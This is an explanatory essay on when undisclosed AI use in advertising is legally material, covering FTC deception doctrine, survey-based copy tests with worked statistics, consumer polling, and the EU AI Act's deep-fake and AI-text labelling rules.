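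Wright (2015), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Joshua D. Wright*, argued that the evidence rebutted the presumption of materiality. Of 3,840 visitors to Nomi's website in the relevant period, 146 (3.8%) opted out, well above the usual rate for online advertising. He concluded that people who disliked the tracking had taken the first and easiest chance to avoid it, so the missing opt-out in shops did not affect their choices. He also argued that presumptions are shortcuts that should help the analysis of harm, not replace it.

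The majority replied in *Statement of Chairwoman Ramirez, Commissioner Brill, and Commissioner McSweeny* (2015) that the 3.8% figure doesn't show what the other 96.2% intended. Some may have planned to opt out in a shop because they were unwilling to give an unfamiliar company their phone's identifier, which the website required. Others may have meant to avoid shops that used the system, and would have assumed that a shop without a notice didn't use it. The majority also held that materiality depends on a claim's likely effect on someone who read and believed it, not on how many people it reaches.

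The majority were right that the statistic doesn't distinguish indifferent visitors from those who were waiting. But they had no direct evidence that anyone was waiting, so they relied on the presumption of materiality. Commissioner Ohlhausen, the other dissenter, called this "de facto strict liability". *In the Matter of Nomi Technologies, Inc* (Manne, Sperry and Szoka, 2015) argues that the FTC had seldom weighed conflicting evidence on materiality and had never published guidance on what would rebut a presumption. Because Nomi settled, no court ruled on these issues.

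A company therefore takes more risk by making a promise about its AI use than by saying nothing. A fashion brand that advertises "no AI, real models only" and then uses an AI-generated model has made a false express claim, which the FTC can presume is material. A competitor that uses the same generated model without mentioning it has made no express claim. Wright worried that cases like Nomi's would discourage companies from volunteering information. That worry is weaker for a "no AI" promise, because a brand makes it expecting it to sell clothes.

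### Deception about who is speaking

Since *Colgate-Palmolive*, a false belief about the proof behind a claim can be material even if the claim is true. The FTC reasons similarly about advertisements that look like something else, most fully in its *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016), announced in December 2015.

In one of its examples, a bookseller mailed people what looked like a review torn from a magazine. The paper was glossy, the left edge was ripped, part of an unrelated article appeared on the back, and a handwritten-looking note said "Try this. It works! J." The FTC alleged deception without disputing anything the advertisement claimed about the book. In another, a 1989 television programme called "Consumer Challenge" promised that investigative reporters would examine a brand of sunglasses, but it was an advertisement for the sunglasses.

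The FTC identifies two ways a disguised advertisement changes what people do. They may trust the message more than they would if they knew it came from a seller, and they may read or watch something they would otherwise have skipped. The FTC therefore presumes that the deception is material when an advertisement poses as a news article, an independent review, scientific research, or a communication from a government or bank.

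It allows an exception for paid product placement in entertainment. If a character in a drama drinks a particular cola and the programme makes no objective claim about it, there is no claim for viewers to trust more because they think it is unpaid. Whether the company paid for the scene is therefore unlikely to affect what they buy.

### Content disguised as human-made

Undisclosed AI use is only partly comparable to the disguised selling in the FTC's examples, though people who object to it often treat the two as the same. In those examples, people didn't know that a seller was behind the message, and AI use usually doesn't hide that. A shopper reading about a shirt on a retailer's website knows that the retailer wants to sell it, and she has the same reason to be sceptical whether a copywriter or a language model drafted the text.

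The comparison holds where people believe a message because they think a person witnessed, tested or judged something. A reader trusts an account of a flood partly because she assumes a reporter went there or spoke to someone who did. A patient trusts a letter about his test results because he assumes a doctor looked at them. If a model wrote the text and nobody checked it, both are relying on work that nobody did, much as the book buyers relied on a reviewer who didn't exist. If the doctor did read the results, it matters less who wrote the letter.

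The generated sunset behind the perfume bottle falls on the other side, close to the cola can, because the commercial makes no objective claim.

The FTC's point about attention is harder to limit. Some people skip whatever they recognise as AI-made. If they watch a commercial to the end because they think it was filmed, the undisclosed AI has affected their conduct toward the advertisement, which the FTC's wording covers. Read literally, that wording would make AI origin material wherever enough people dislike AI. That goes well beyond the cases the FTC had in mind, where the disguise made people less wary of a seller. A viewer who knows she is watching a commercial but misjudges how the company made it loses a few seconds of attention. A drop in clicks on labelled advertisements wouldn't settle whether AI use is material either, because the label itself may put people off.

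### When the product is exactly as shown

A shop might sell a print of a heron made by an image generator. The buyer sees exactly what she will receive and likes it, but she assumes that someone drew it. Nobody has posed as an independent reviewer or faked a test, and the print would look the same if a person had drawn it.

The FTC doesn't ask whether consumer preferences are justified. It cites *Algoma Lumber*, a 1934 Supreme Court case about companies that sold yellow pine as "California white pine". Justice Cardozo wrote in that case that the public is entitled to get what it chooses, even if caprice, fashion or ignorance dictates the choice. The FTC also quotes a standard summary of US tort law, under which "sentimental considerations" can be material. But it adds that a real difference between products is immaterial if it is unlikely to affect choices. So the heron's origin is material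 if it is likely to affect buyers' choices, which nobody can determine by looking at the print.

A wish for a hand-drawn heron is a process preference, like a wish for union-made clothes or free-range eggs. Kysar (2004), in *Preferences for Processes*, argued for respecting such preferences. He opposed a distinction, found in trade law, food regulation and free-speech cases, that treats facts about a product as a proper basis for choice and facts about its production as a presumptively improper one. Its defenders suspected that process preferences came from unjustified alarm or were a cover for protectionism. Kysar thought the distinction "far too thin" for the range of reasons people have, which he discusses as instrumental, expressive and ethical. The heron's buyer could have any of them. She may take a drawing as a sign of care, want to give her sister something a person made, or object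 to software trained on unpaid artists' work.

Kysar also noticed that relying on what people already buy is circular. What shoppers choose depends on what they have been told, so their choices can't determine what they should be told. A shop can't use strong sales of unlabelled AI prints as evidence that its customers don't care, because the customers never had the chance to show that they do.

One argument against requiring disclosure is that information is costly and more of it doesn't always improve outcomes. Mufarrige (2026), the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, made this point while speaking for himself in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*. Car buyers need to know the full price, but an account of internal combustion would overwhelm them. He cited a 1981 article by Howard Beales, Richard Craswell and Steven Salop on the regulation of consumer information.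 He also said privacy is often a "secondary characteristic", so claims about it may be less likely to be material than claims about price or function. How a company made the advertisement for a sofa seems less closely related to the sofa than privacy is to an app.

Craswell, a Stanford law professor, wrote in a passage that Manne and colleagues quote that a statement may inform people accurately in one respect and mislead them in another. Someone then has to weigh the two effects, unless any misleading effect is enough to condemn the statement. An AI label on an accurate picture of a sofa can tell shoppers how the retailer made the picture, but it may also lead some to conclude that the sofa isn't real or that the shop is a fraud. An honest retailer then loses sales because of a false belief that the label created.

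US courts have taken such costs seriously. Kysar discusses *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy*, a case about a Vermont law that required labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. Federal regulators had found no significant difference between this milk and milk from untreated cows. In 1996 an appeals court blocked the law, holding that consumer curiosity alone did not justify compelling producers to speak.

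Another worry is that disclosure would have no clear limit. Some buyers want to know whether the photographer earned a fair wage, whether a retoucher narrowed the model's waist, or how much electricity the image generator used. If buyers' interest in AI use is enough to require a label, it is hard to see why their interest in these other facts isn't.

This last objection is strong against a general duty to describe processes but weaker against the law of deception, which requires disclosure only when a false belief is likely to affect a choice. The FTC's price evidence helps to identify those cases. People often pay more for a handmade bowl than for a similar factory-made one, so human origin is part of what they are buying. The same is probably true of original drawings, portraits and some songs. But buyers don't pay more for a sofa because a photographer took its picture. The heron print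 lies between these cases, though a shop that charged a local artist's prices for it would have trouble arguing that authorship didn't matter to its customers. Someone would still have to show, as in the Alaskan crafts case, that buyers assumed a person had made it.

### The European transactional decision

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the counterpart of materiality is the likely effect on a consumer's transactional decision. The directive defines a transactional decision as any decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or exercise a contractual right over it, including a decision not to act.

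The Court of Justice of the EU read the definition of a transactional decision broadly in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013). An Italian supermarket had advertised a discounted laptop that a customer couldn't find in the shop. The Court held that the decision to enter the shop was transactional because it was directly related to the decision to buy. By that logic, honest photographs on the product page wouldn't excuse a flattering sofa advertisement in the EU, just as they wouldn't in the US.

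The directive gives process preferences firmer support than US law does. It lists the method of manufacture among the main characteristics that traders must not mislead people about, and an amendment that member states had to apply from 27 September 2026 adds environmental and social characteristics. A shop that implied that an artist drew the heron would be misleading people about a listed characteristic. A court would still have to find that the average consumer would probably have decided differently, and the directive does not presume that express claims meet this test. The directive bans a few practices regardless of whether they would change a consumer's decision, such as paying for editorial content to promote a product without making the payment clear, but using AI without saying so is not one of them.

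### Questions for a reviewer

Someone reviewing one piece of content can take the questions in this order.

1. What false belief, if any, does the content leave people with about the product, the evidence for it, or the person speaking? If there is none, the AI involvement is not material.
2. Does the belief concern health, safety, price, performance or another central characteristic? If so, treat it as material and correct the content.
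3. Did the advertiser state it expressly, or intend people to believe it? If so, presume that it matters unless there is good evidence that it doesn't.
4. Do people trust the content because they think a human being witnessed, tested or judged something, when nobody did?
5. Is human authorship part of what people are paying for? A higher price for comparable human-made work is a good sign that it is.
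6. If the answers to questions 2 to 5 are all no, what would people do differently if they knew? They might buy something else, pay less, or decide not to share a story or give to an appeal. If the reviewer can only guess, the next step is to ask them.

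## Measuring deception and materiality with a survey experiment

Researchers usually run a *copy test* to find out what message people take from an advertisement. In this survey experiment, they show the advertisement to one group and an altered version to another, ask both groups the same questions, and compare the answers.

The FTC can judge for itself what an advertisement conveys, but a company that sues a competitor for false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal law, often needs a survey. *Johnson & Johnson-Merck Consumer Pharmaceuticals Company v. Rhone-Poulenc Rorer Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1994), a ruling on Maalox antacids by the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, explains that the company must show that a claim actually misleads buyers unless the claim is literally false. Much of the US case law on copy tests, which are surveys of how consumers understand an ad, therefore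 comes from lawsuits between competitors.

### Choosing the people, the control and the questions

The researcher first decides whose beliefs matter, usually those of people who might buy the product. *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), a chapter of a manual for US judges, describes a dispute over software that police departments use for digital evidence. The survey questioned people who used photographs in police work but had no say in buying the software. For the sofa picture, the right people might be adults who expect to buy a sofa within a year. The retailer's designers would be a poor choice because they are better than most shoppers at spotting a generated image.

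The researcher then assigns these people at random to a test cell or a control cell. The test cell sees the advertisement as it ran, and the control cell sees it with only the suspect element removed or corrected. For the sofa, the control might add the line "Computer-generated picture, not a photograph" under the picture. Some people in the control cell will still say that they saw a photograph, because they missed the line or guessed. Courts call these answers noise. The researcher subtracts the control cell's share of these answers from the test cell's share to estimate the share of people the uncorrected picture misled.

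A badly chosen control can hide deception. If the control were a second generated picture that looked just as much like a photograph, the difference between the two cells would be zero, even if every viewer was wrong. A control can also differ too much from the original picture. A pencil sketch of the sofa would correct the belief that the picture was taken with a camera, but fewer people might want the sofa simply because the sketch is dull.

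Open questions come first, such as "What did this advertisement tell you about the sofa?" Closed questions, which offer a list of answers, come later because the list suggests answers to people. Diamond and colleagues cite a survey that asked what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. Given five options, 62% chose "to think for themselves", but only 5% gave that answer unprompted.

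The answer options can also bias responses. One survey about a shampoo commercial asked how many brands each woman in a test had tried, and offered "one", "two", "three", "four" or "five or more". Each woman had tried one, but 95% of those who answered said two or more. Across several studies, questions that invite a "yes" or "agree" inflated agreement by about 10%, so "Do you agree that this is a photograph?" is a bad question. A "don't know" option reduces guessing, though it may also let people with a real opinion avoid giving it.

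Diamond and colleagues note that people answering an open question may leave out anything that seems self-evident. A shopper who assumes that a camera took the picture will probably talk about the colour. The researcher therefore also needs a closed question about how the company made the picture, and uses the control cell to remove the guesses that this question provokes.

### An invented example

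Suppose the generated sofa matches the real one exactly, so the only false belief at issue is that the picture is a photograph of it. The retailer tests the picture on 600 likely buyers, 300 each in a test group and a control group. In the test group, 45% take the picture for a photograph of the real sofa, compared with 15% in the control group, for a net figure of 30 percentage points. These figures are invented.

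Another 600 people would give a slightly different answer. The usual 95% margin of error for a difference between two cells of 300 is

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 300 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 300) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 points either way. The true net figure is therefore probably between 23 and 37 points, and even the bottom of that range is a lot of people.

### How many misled people are enough

Courts have accepted less than a net 30 points. In the Third Circuit's *Novartis Consumer Health, Inc. v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck Consumer Pharmaceuticals Co* (2002), Novartis objected to an antacid called Mylanta Night Time Strength. Antacids wear off within an hour, but Novartis said the name and label implied relief all night. Its expert surveyed 432 people. About 30% of those who saw the Night Time label took that message from it, against fewer than 5% of those who saw Mylanta Extra Strength, for a net 25 points.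 Johnson & Johnson-Merck replied that the survey had to show what the name conveyed, rather than what the whole label conveyed. Since 60% of the people who took the all-night message referred to the name, the court calculated that the name had misled at least 15% of the sample and held that this was enough.

Other cases show how loose the threshold is.

| Case | Share misled | Result |
|---|---|---|
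| *Coca-Cola v. Tropicana* (1982) | 7.5% | Enough, on appeal |
| *Johnson & Johnson-Merck v. Rhone-Poulenc Rorer* (1994) | 7.5% | Not enough |
| *Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck* (2002) | 15% for the name, 25% for the whole label | Enough |
| *R.J. Reynolds v. Loew's Theatres* (1980) | 20% to 33% | Enough for a preliminary injunction |
| *McNeilab v. American Home Products* (1980) | 23% | Enough |

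A lawyer could reasonably tell the retailer that 20% is dangerous, that 15% probably is too, and that below 10% the outcome is hard to predict. But percentages don't settle every case. In a dispute over Havana Club, a rum made in Puerto Rico, about 18% of survey respondents were wrong about where it came from. *Third Circuit Indicates Judicial Disenchantment With Consumer Survey Evidence*, by the US law firm Kelley Drye, explains that the Third Circuit set the survey aside because no reasonable reading of the label was misleading. A clear line of text under the sofa picture might protect the retailer in the same way, even though 15% of the control cell missed it.

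Under its 1983 policy statement, the FTC needs to show only that a practice misleads a "significant minority" of consumers, but people still dispute its surveys. When it challenged ECM BioFilms over claims that plastic was "biodegradable", an administrative law judge rejected one survey partly because it was a single pop-up question that people had to answer to reach a web page, according to Kelley Drye's *Administrative Law Judge Rejects FTC's Claim*. The full Commission nevertheless found deception. Midpage's *ECM BioFilms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* reports that surveys by experts on both sides found that a significant minority understood the word as the FTC alleged.

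In the Maalox case, the parties disputed which survey answers to count. The commercials called Maalox "the strongest antacid there is". This was true of the liquid in a laboratory beaker, but it did not mean that Maalox relieved indigestion better. The defence expert counted 7.5% of answers to open questions as linking strength to better relief. The trial judge thought this count was a little strict but still found that too few people had made the link. When interviewers asked what Maalox was strongest "at doing", about 90% said in substance that it was strongest at giving relief. The majority accepted the trial judge's view that this question was leading.

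Judge Alito dissented. He thought a court should ask what share of the people who interpret a claim get it wrong, leaving out those who ignored it. Otherwise an advertiser could mislead the public and escape liability because most viewers had ignored the claim.

The same disagreement would arise over generated pictures, because few shoppers consider how a shop made a picture until a researcher asks. Alito's approach seems better here. People can rely on an assumption that never comes to mind, as drivers do when they assume their brakes work, so a neutral closed question is a fair way to detect it. A closed question can still overstate the result if its wording suggests an answer, and a control cell may not fix this. In the Mylanta case, the trial judge said the control had removed any such bias, but the Third Circuit declined to go that far, since leading questions might affect the test cell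 more than the control.

### Testing whether the belief changes a choice

Showing that people hold a false belief doesn't show that it affects what they buy. *Conducting Materiality Surveys for False Advertising Litigation*, by the litigation consultancy IMS Legal Strategies, notes that a company suing under the Lanham Act often has to prove materiality even after a judge has found the advertisement false. In a design described in the National Law Review, two groups of a brand's customers see an unbranded list of a product's features. One list includes the disputed claims and the other omits or corrects them. Both groups then rate on a five-point scale how likely they are to buy the product.

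The retailer can add the same scale to its copy test. It should ask about the likelihood of buying before it asks how the retailer made the picture, because the second question might worry people who had not thought about AI. Suppose that 40% of the test cell and 36% of the control cell say they are very or somewhat likely to buy the sofa.

The retailer would care about this difference, because it would have lost a tenth of its likely buyers. But the margin of error is now about 8 points, so the true effect could range from a 12-point fall to a 4-point rise. If the correction had no effect, a gap at least this big would turn up by chance about three times in ten.

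A larger survey would help. Researchers often aim for 80% power, meaning that a survey would detect a real difference of the expected size four times in five. For a fall from 40% to 36%, each cell needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.36 × 0.64) / 0.04² ≈ 2,300 people

which is 4,600 in all. Here 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 sets the power. With 300 in each cell, the retailer would detect a real 4-point fall only about one time in six. Because the difference enters the formula as a square, detecting a 2-point fall would take more than 9,000 people per cell.

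An advertiser trying to rebut a presumption of materiality could commission a small survey and report "no significant difference", even though the survey could have detected only a very large one. A result supports immateriality only if every effect within its margin of error is too small to matter.

The average also obscures the effect on the people who matter most, the roughly 30 in every 100 respondents whose belief the correction can change. If all the lost buyers were among them, a 4-point fall overall means that about 13% of the people it corrected no longer wanted the sofa. Some may have objected to the line itself, though, perhaps because "computer-generated" made the shop seem cheap. Adding a group that sees a real photograph with an equally prominent line about something harmless could help separate the two effects.

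Even a large survey measures only what people say they would buy when they aren't spending money. Field data on clicks and sales avoid that problem but don't show what people believed.

### Why "would you want to know?" is a poor test

Asking people whether they would want to know about AI use is much cheaper, and large majorities say yes. But the question doesn't give them a decision that knowing could change, and it doesn't mention possible downsides of disclosure, such as higher prices, longer advertisements or labels on everything else. People would also like to know many other things. PPC Land reported that in the IAB's study with Sonata Insights, 35% of young consumers wanted advertisers to disclose digitally adjusted images, 31% manipulated photo shoots, and 23% stock photographs. Few regulators would consider an undisclosed stock photograph deceptive.

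The Pew Research Center (2025) asked a slightly different question, about how important it was "for you to be able to tell" AI work from human work. Its 76% combined the 46% who said it was extremely important with the 30% who said it was very important. The IAB restated this in its first framework as the share who "would like to know" when generative AI is used, which Pew did not ask. Someone may want to be able to spot a fake video of a politician without wanting a notice under a picture of a sofa.

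Pew's imagined cases, such as the painting, gave more mixed results. About half the sample answered each one. For a song, 58% said that learning about the AI would not change their views, and 53% said the same about a helpful customer service chat. But 71% said they would feel less favourable toward a candidate who had used AI to write a speech they liked. Many of the large majority who want to be able to tell whether AI was used therefore expect that knowing would make no difference to them.

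These questions are closer to a test of materiality because each concerns a specific use. But they still ask about feelings, and the phrase "Later, you find out" may remind people of being tricked. They also ask people to predict their own reactions. Diamond and colleagues warn that such predictions are unreliable when the situation is very different from anything the person has faced. Their example is asking Americans just before September 11, 2001 whether they would volunteer for military service if someone bombed Washington.

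Polls about labelling policy measure support for disclosure rules. In Verasight's *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support*, about seven in ten of 1,509 US adults favoured "requiring clear labels" on content that AI had generated or heavily modified. In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life*, 73.7% said that political campaigns should always disclose AI use in their messages, and only 8.0% chose disclosure when the content is misleading. Politicians may fairly treat these answers as a reason to pass a labelling law, but the answers don't show that voters would choose differently if they knew about the AI use.

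### What people say about AI advertisements

Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising*, from August 2026, reports that 49% of US adults viewed businesses' use of AI to create advertisements negatively, 19% positively and 32% neutrally. Three in four accepted AI for brainstorming or early drafts if the business clearly disclosed it, and 53% accepted it for the final text, images or videos. But 62% said that creating people or voices with AI was unacceptable even with clear disclosure, so a label wouldn't satisfy them and they object to more than deception. Because the survey asked for opinions about a business practice, it leaves open whether they would stop buying.

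The IAB study surveyed 505 US consumers aged 16 to 43 and 104 advertising executives between October 2025 and January 2026. Of the executives, 82% believed that these consumers felt very or somewhat positive about AI-generated advertisements, but only 45% of the consumers said they did, according to MarketingProfs' *AI Ads*. This 37-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. The IAB also stressed that the gap had widened from 32 points in 2024, but that survey had only 75 executives and 300 consumers, and samples this small could easily produce a 5-point change by chance.

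The study's full title, as given by MarTech Series, ends with the claim that disclosure can close the gap. The main support for this seems to be that 73% of the young consumers said clear disclosure would increase their likelihood of buying or have no effect on it. That figure combines two different answers, so disclosure could still reduce sales if most of the 73% expected no effect and most of the rest expected to buy less.

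### The wrong audience and old results

Age affects the answers so much that the wrong sample can reverse a conclusion. In the Pew Research Center survey, 66% of adults under 30 said they would like a painting less if they learned that AI made it, compared with 36% of those 65 and older. A gallery that sells mainly to pensioners would learn little from a panel of students. The IAB's sample had nobody over 43, so it can't be used to find out what a stairlift maker's customers think. A survey of US adults would be the wrong evidence for a toy advertisement aimed at six-year-olds, whose beliefs are harder to measure because the questions have to suit their age.

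Results also go out of date. In the Gallup survey, 79% of adults had seen advertisements in the previous 30 days that looked AI-made. Gallup also found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year. These trends could push the two parts of the retailer's test in opposite directions. As people get used to generated pictures, fewer may assume that the sofa picture is a photograph, so the net 30 points would shrink. If dislike of AI grows at the same time, those who still assume it is a photograph may care more when they learn the truth. An advertiser relying on a two-year-old test could be wrong about both. It would need to rerun both cells at the same time, because comparing a new test cell with an old control would mix the effect of the picture with the change in the public.

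## The European Union's test for deep fakes and AI-written text

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has required deployers to disclose deep fakes, as well as AI-generated or AI-altered text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Both duties apply whether or not knowing about the AI would change what anyone does. A retailer could therefore have to label a picture of a sofa even if a survey found that none of its shoppers cared how the picture was made.

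The Act defines a deep fake in one sentence, so businesses depend on the European Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026 for the detail. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission calls them a first interpretation and expects to revise them. But it wrote them partly for the national authorities that enforce the Act, so an advertiser who ignores them is likely to face objections from those authorities.

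### Who has to disclose

The duty falls on the deployer, meaning whoever decides to use the AI system and how to use it. According to the European Commission, an advertiser that lets its agency decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer. The furniture retailer probably is one if it tells its agency to generate the rooms with AI. Employees who follow a company's instructions are not separate deployers, and a company that hires freelancers remains responsible for what they generate on its behalf.

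A company outside the EU is a deployer if it foresees that people in the EU will see the result, and posting a deep fake on the open internet is enough to meet that condition. Someone who makes deep fakes for fun and shares them on social media has no duty to label them, but an influencer who regularly earns money from their posts is acting professionally and must do so. Platforms and broadcasters that only carry other people's content are not deployers. Deep fakes generated before 2 August 2026 need no label, but a deployer who generates text in July 2026 and publishes it that September must label it.

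### Resembling something that exists

Content is a deep fake only if it resembles an existing person, object, place, entity or event and falsely appears authentic or truthful.

Under the Act's preamble, the resemblance must be "appreciable". The European Commission interprets this as a high level of similarity, which the deployer judges by comparing the content with its subject, including each distinctive feature. The match need not be exact, so a generated handbag with a famous maker's clasp and stitching could qualify even if the logo is garbled.

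The Commission says the existence criterion is met if the subject "exists, can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed". On that reading, Mia, the fashion brand's invented influencer, meets it because a woman like her could exist, but dragons, elephants driving cars and people flying unaided do not. This criterion is the contentious one, because a picture of an invented woman arguably resembles no existing person.

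The Commission bases its reading on the purpose of the rule, which is to reduce deception and misinformation as well as impersonation. A generated film of a flood in an invented town can alarm viewers as much as one set in Porto. But the wording of the Act supports a narrower reading. If "existing" covers everything plausible, the word excludes almost nothing beyond what the fourth criterion already excludes, since few people would take a dragon for real footage. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls "existing" the key word of the definition, which is hard to reconcile with a reading that makes it nearly redundant. If the Court of Justice preferred the narrower meaning, Mia would need no label under this rule, but a clone of a real racing driver's voice still would. Until the Court decides, labelling her is safer.

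The list of subjects excludes even less. The Commission counts invented avatars as persons, along with replicas of real people, and it covers a person's voice and behaviour as well as their face. Objects include consumer goods, buildings and artworks. "Entities" are animals and other living things, so the puppies in a robot-toy advertisement would qualify. Events are realistic scenes, including someone providing a service, so the generated wipe that lifts red wine from a carpet is an event involving objects. It is hard to think of a realistic advertising picture that this criterion would exclude. Whether content counts as a deep fake therefore depends almost entirely on whether it gives a false appearance.

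### Appearing authentic or truthful

The European Commission distinguishes authenticity from truthfulness. Content is authentic if its source or the way it came about is what it appears to be, for example if a real person spoke, a real animal behaved like that, or the event unfolded as shown. Content is truthful if what it conveys is factually correct. Because the definition says "authentic or truthful", a false appearance of either is enough to meet this part of the definition.

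One of the Commission's examples is a realistic avatar of a chief executive that congratulates employees on the past year's results. The video is a deep fake because employees would think he had recorded it, even if the results are accurate and he approved every word. In the United States, the Supreme Court objected to Colgate's fake sandpaper test because the company offered it as proof. The EU rule doesn't require content to be offered as proof, so a false impression of who spoke can be enough to make a video a deep fake.

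AI-generated or altered content may not be a deep fake if, given the context, the people likely to see it don't expect it to be authentic. The Commission's examples include a film in which real actors perform against a generated prairie, and a science presenter who walks through mountains while an AI-altered background shows how far the glaciers have retreated. But the Commission thinks that audiences do form false beliefs about fully generated actors, de-aged faces and simulated performances, even in a film. Photographic realism makes content more likely to be a deep fake, but is not enough to make it one.

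The rule could in principle weaken over time as people learn to assume that any picture might be generated. The Commission has resisted a similar argument about chatbots. Article 50 also lets chatbot providers skip telling people that they are talking to AI if this is obvious, but the Commission says that general awareness of chatbots doesn't mean people recognise one when they meet it. The same reasoning would apply to pictures.

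### How the test differs from consumer law

The European Commission separates the false appearance of a deep fake from deception in consumer law, and three differences matter in practice.

Intent has no role, so no one enforcing the rule has to prove bad faith.

The audience for deep fakes is also wider than the average consumer, the standard in consumer law. The European Commission uses a similar average person for chatbots but rejects that approach for deep fakes. The deployer has to consider everyone who will foreseeably see the content, including children, older people and people who know little about AI, and the content may qualify as a deep fake even if it would fool only those groups. The deployer need not account for strangers passing the content on beyond its intended channels, so something made for a company newsletter doesn't have to be judged as if the whole public would see it.

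The retailer's copy test would therefore need a broader sample than adults who plan to buy a sofa this year if the picture appeared on a public social network. The share of misled people in the whole sample would matter less than the share among, say, those over 70, and the Commission sets no percentage for either. One American court found 7.5% too low, but that result might be enough in the EU if most of the people misled were old.

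Finally, the test doesn't require anyone to show that the content affected a purchase or any other decision. The half of the retailer's survey that asked how likely people were to buy the sofa is therefore irrelevant to whether the picture is a deep fake.

The EU rule is therefore much broader than the law of deception, but its consequences are milder. An advertiser must correct or withdraw a deceptive advertisement, whereas it can keep running a deep fake that is labeled and breaks no other law. A lower threshold is easier to justify when the remedy is only a label, as long as labels do little harm to honest advertisers.

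### The Commission's advertising examples

The European Commission keeps the two concepts apart, but for products it applies a test close to the one in consumer law. A generated picture of a product is a deep fake if it can mislead people about the product's appearance, characteristics or use, for example by making it look more appealing than it is. An advertisement that shows a real car on a generated road is not a deep fake if it is unlikely to mislead people about the car.

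The Commission says that disclosing a deep fake doesn't make misleading advertising lawful. If an AI-generated picture makes a sofa look deeper and softer than it is, the retailer must label the picture under the AI Act, and probably breaches the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive even with the label. Making the picture match the sofa solves both problems.

It is less certain whether a retailer must label an AI-generated picture that shows a sofa accurately. Shoppers may believe that a camera took the picture, and the Commission's definition of authenticity refers to the "creation process", so on a strict reading the picture is inauthentic and needs a label. But for objects, the Commission explains authenticity in terms of their actual appearance and use, and its product example covers only pictures that can mislead about the product. The case against requiring a label is stronger, though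 the retailer has no ruling to rely on.

Whether a background matters depends on what the advertiser is selling. A real sofa in a generated room needs no label. But the law firm Philip Lee's examples of content for the EU's AI icons include real photographs of an empty apartment that AI has furnished. Labeling these photographs makes sense if the apartment is for sale or rent, because furniture affects how large and usable a room looks.

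The Commission is stricter about generated people. It treats a generated depiction of a celebrity influencer in an advertisement as a deep fake, even if the celebrity agreed to it. The person doesn't have to be real, since its examples include a realistic synthetic influencer who tests a sponsored product and simulated customers who use a product in a video styled like a teleshopping channel. In both, viewers would believe that a real person had tried the product. The label corrects that belief, but the test shown never took place, so any claim about how well the product worked still needs other evidence.

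### Evidently creative works

When a deep fake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer still has to disclose the AI involvement, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The European Commission gives the examples of a film with a digital replica of a dead actor and a satirical picture that puts a politician in an absurd scene. This rule doesn't apply to the cheese advertisement with the talking mice, because it is not a deep fake.

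Advertisements may count as "evidently" creative under the Act in some situations, which the Commission assesses case by case. Almost any commercial involves creative choices, and so fits the Commission's basic description of a creative work. But the Commission reads "evidently" strictly, so the audience must also be able to tell from the style, the setting and their own expectations that they are watching something artistic or fictional. Content that is exclusively informative or commercial, and recognisable as such, does not qualify.

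A perfume company might make a two-minute advertisement in which a digital replica of a dead film star crosses a ballroom and vanishes into a mirror. Because the advertisement also tells an evidently fictional story, the company has a good case for a discreet disclosure. The case is much weaker if the replica then holds up the bottle and says that the scent lasts twelve hours. The Commission says that where a deep fake is both informative and creative, the informative character prevails and the ordinary label is necessary. For the same reason, a synthetic influencer who only shows how a product works needs the ordinary label, however stylish the film is.

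The lighter duty affects only how the deep fake must be disclosed. The perfume company would still need any permission the law requires to use the dead star's likeness, and calling the work art doesn't excuse infringing someone's rights.

### Standard editing

The guidelines list edits that count as "standard editing", including noise removal, spelling corrections, small colour adjustments and red-eye removal. This list applies to the provider's duty under Article 50(2) to add machine-readable marks. Providers needn't mark output where the system only helps with standard editing or does not substantially alter the material the user supplied. Advertisers can't rely on the list to decide which edits need no label.

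The European Commission considers editing standard if it doesn't change the content's meaning, style or intent. Lightening a photograph is standard unless it changes the photograph's message. Deleting a background is exempt from marking. A mark is required for swapping a face, altering someone's body shape or skin colour, or adding or removing people in a way that changes a picture's meaning. AI summaries of text also require a mark, but grammar corrections do not.

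The deployer's test is instead whether the edited content falsely appears authentic or truthful to the people who will see it. The Commission gives a separate, shorter list of edits that may be too insignificant to matter, including removing a passer-by, correcting colours and "cosmetic adjustments and enhancements". The two tests often give the same result because a small edit rarely misleads anyone. They differ for the supplement company that puts real bottles in generated kitchens. The software's maker normally has to mark the file because the kitchen is synthetic, but the company doesn't have to label the picture if it gives a true impression of the bottle.

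Slimming a model's waist with AI requires a machine-readable mark because it alters her body shape. It is harder to say whether the edit also makes the photograph a deep fake. That depends on whether it counts as a cosmetic adjustment, which probably depends on what the advertisement sells. The change is arguably minor in an advertisement for earrings, but less so in one for a slimming product, where viewers are looking at the waist.

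Translation shows why deployers shouldn't rely on the provider's exemption. The Commission lists AI translations among the minor alterations that providers need not mark, but it also gives a human-reviewed AI translation as an example of text that needs no label because of the review. The review would be irrelevant if translations never needed a label.

### Text on matters of public interest

Text can't be a deep fake under the Act, as Tech Policy Press points out, because the definition covers only images, audio and video. A separate rule in Article 50(4) covers AI text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. That rule has no test of false appearance, so even accurate text needs a label.

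The European Commission says that publishing a text means making it available to a fairly large and indeterminate group of readers, whether or not they pay. This excludes private letters, internal company documents, and a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user. For the rule to apply, the text must also aim to convey knowledge, facts or opinions. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, the environment, consumer safety, and any economic or cultural development that may be a subject of public debate. The Commission's examples are an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, a lifestyle article that compares diets for a disease, a listed company's report to investors, and a weather service's storm warning.

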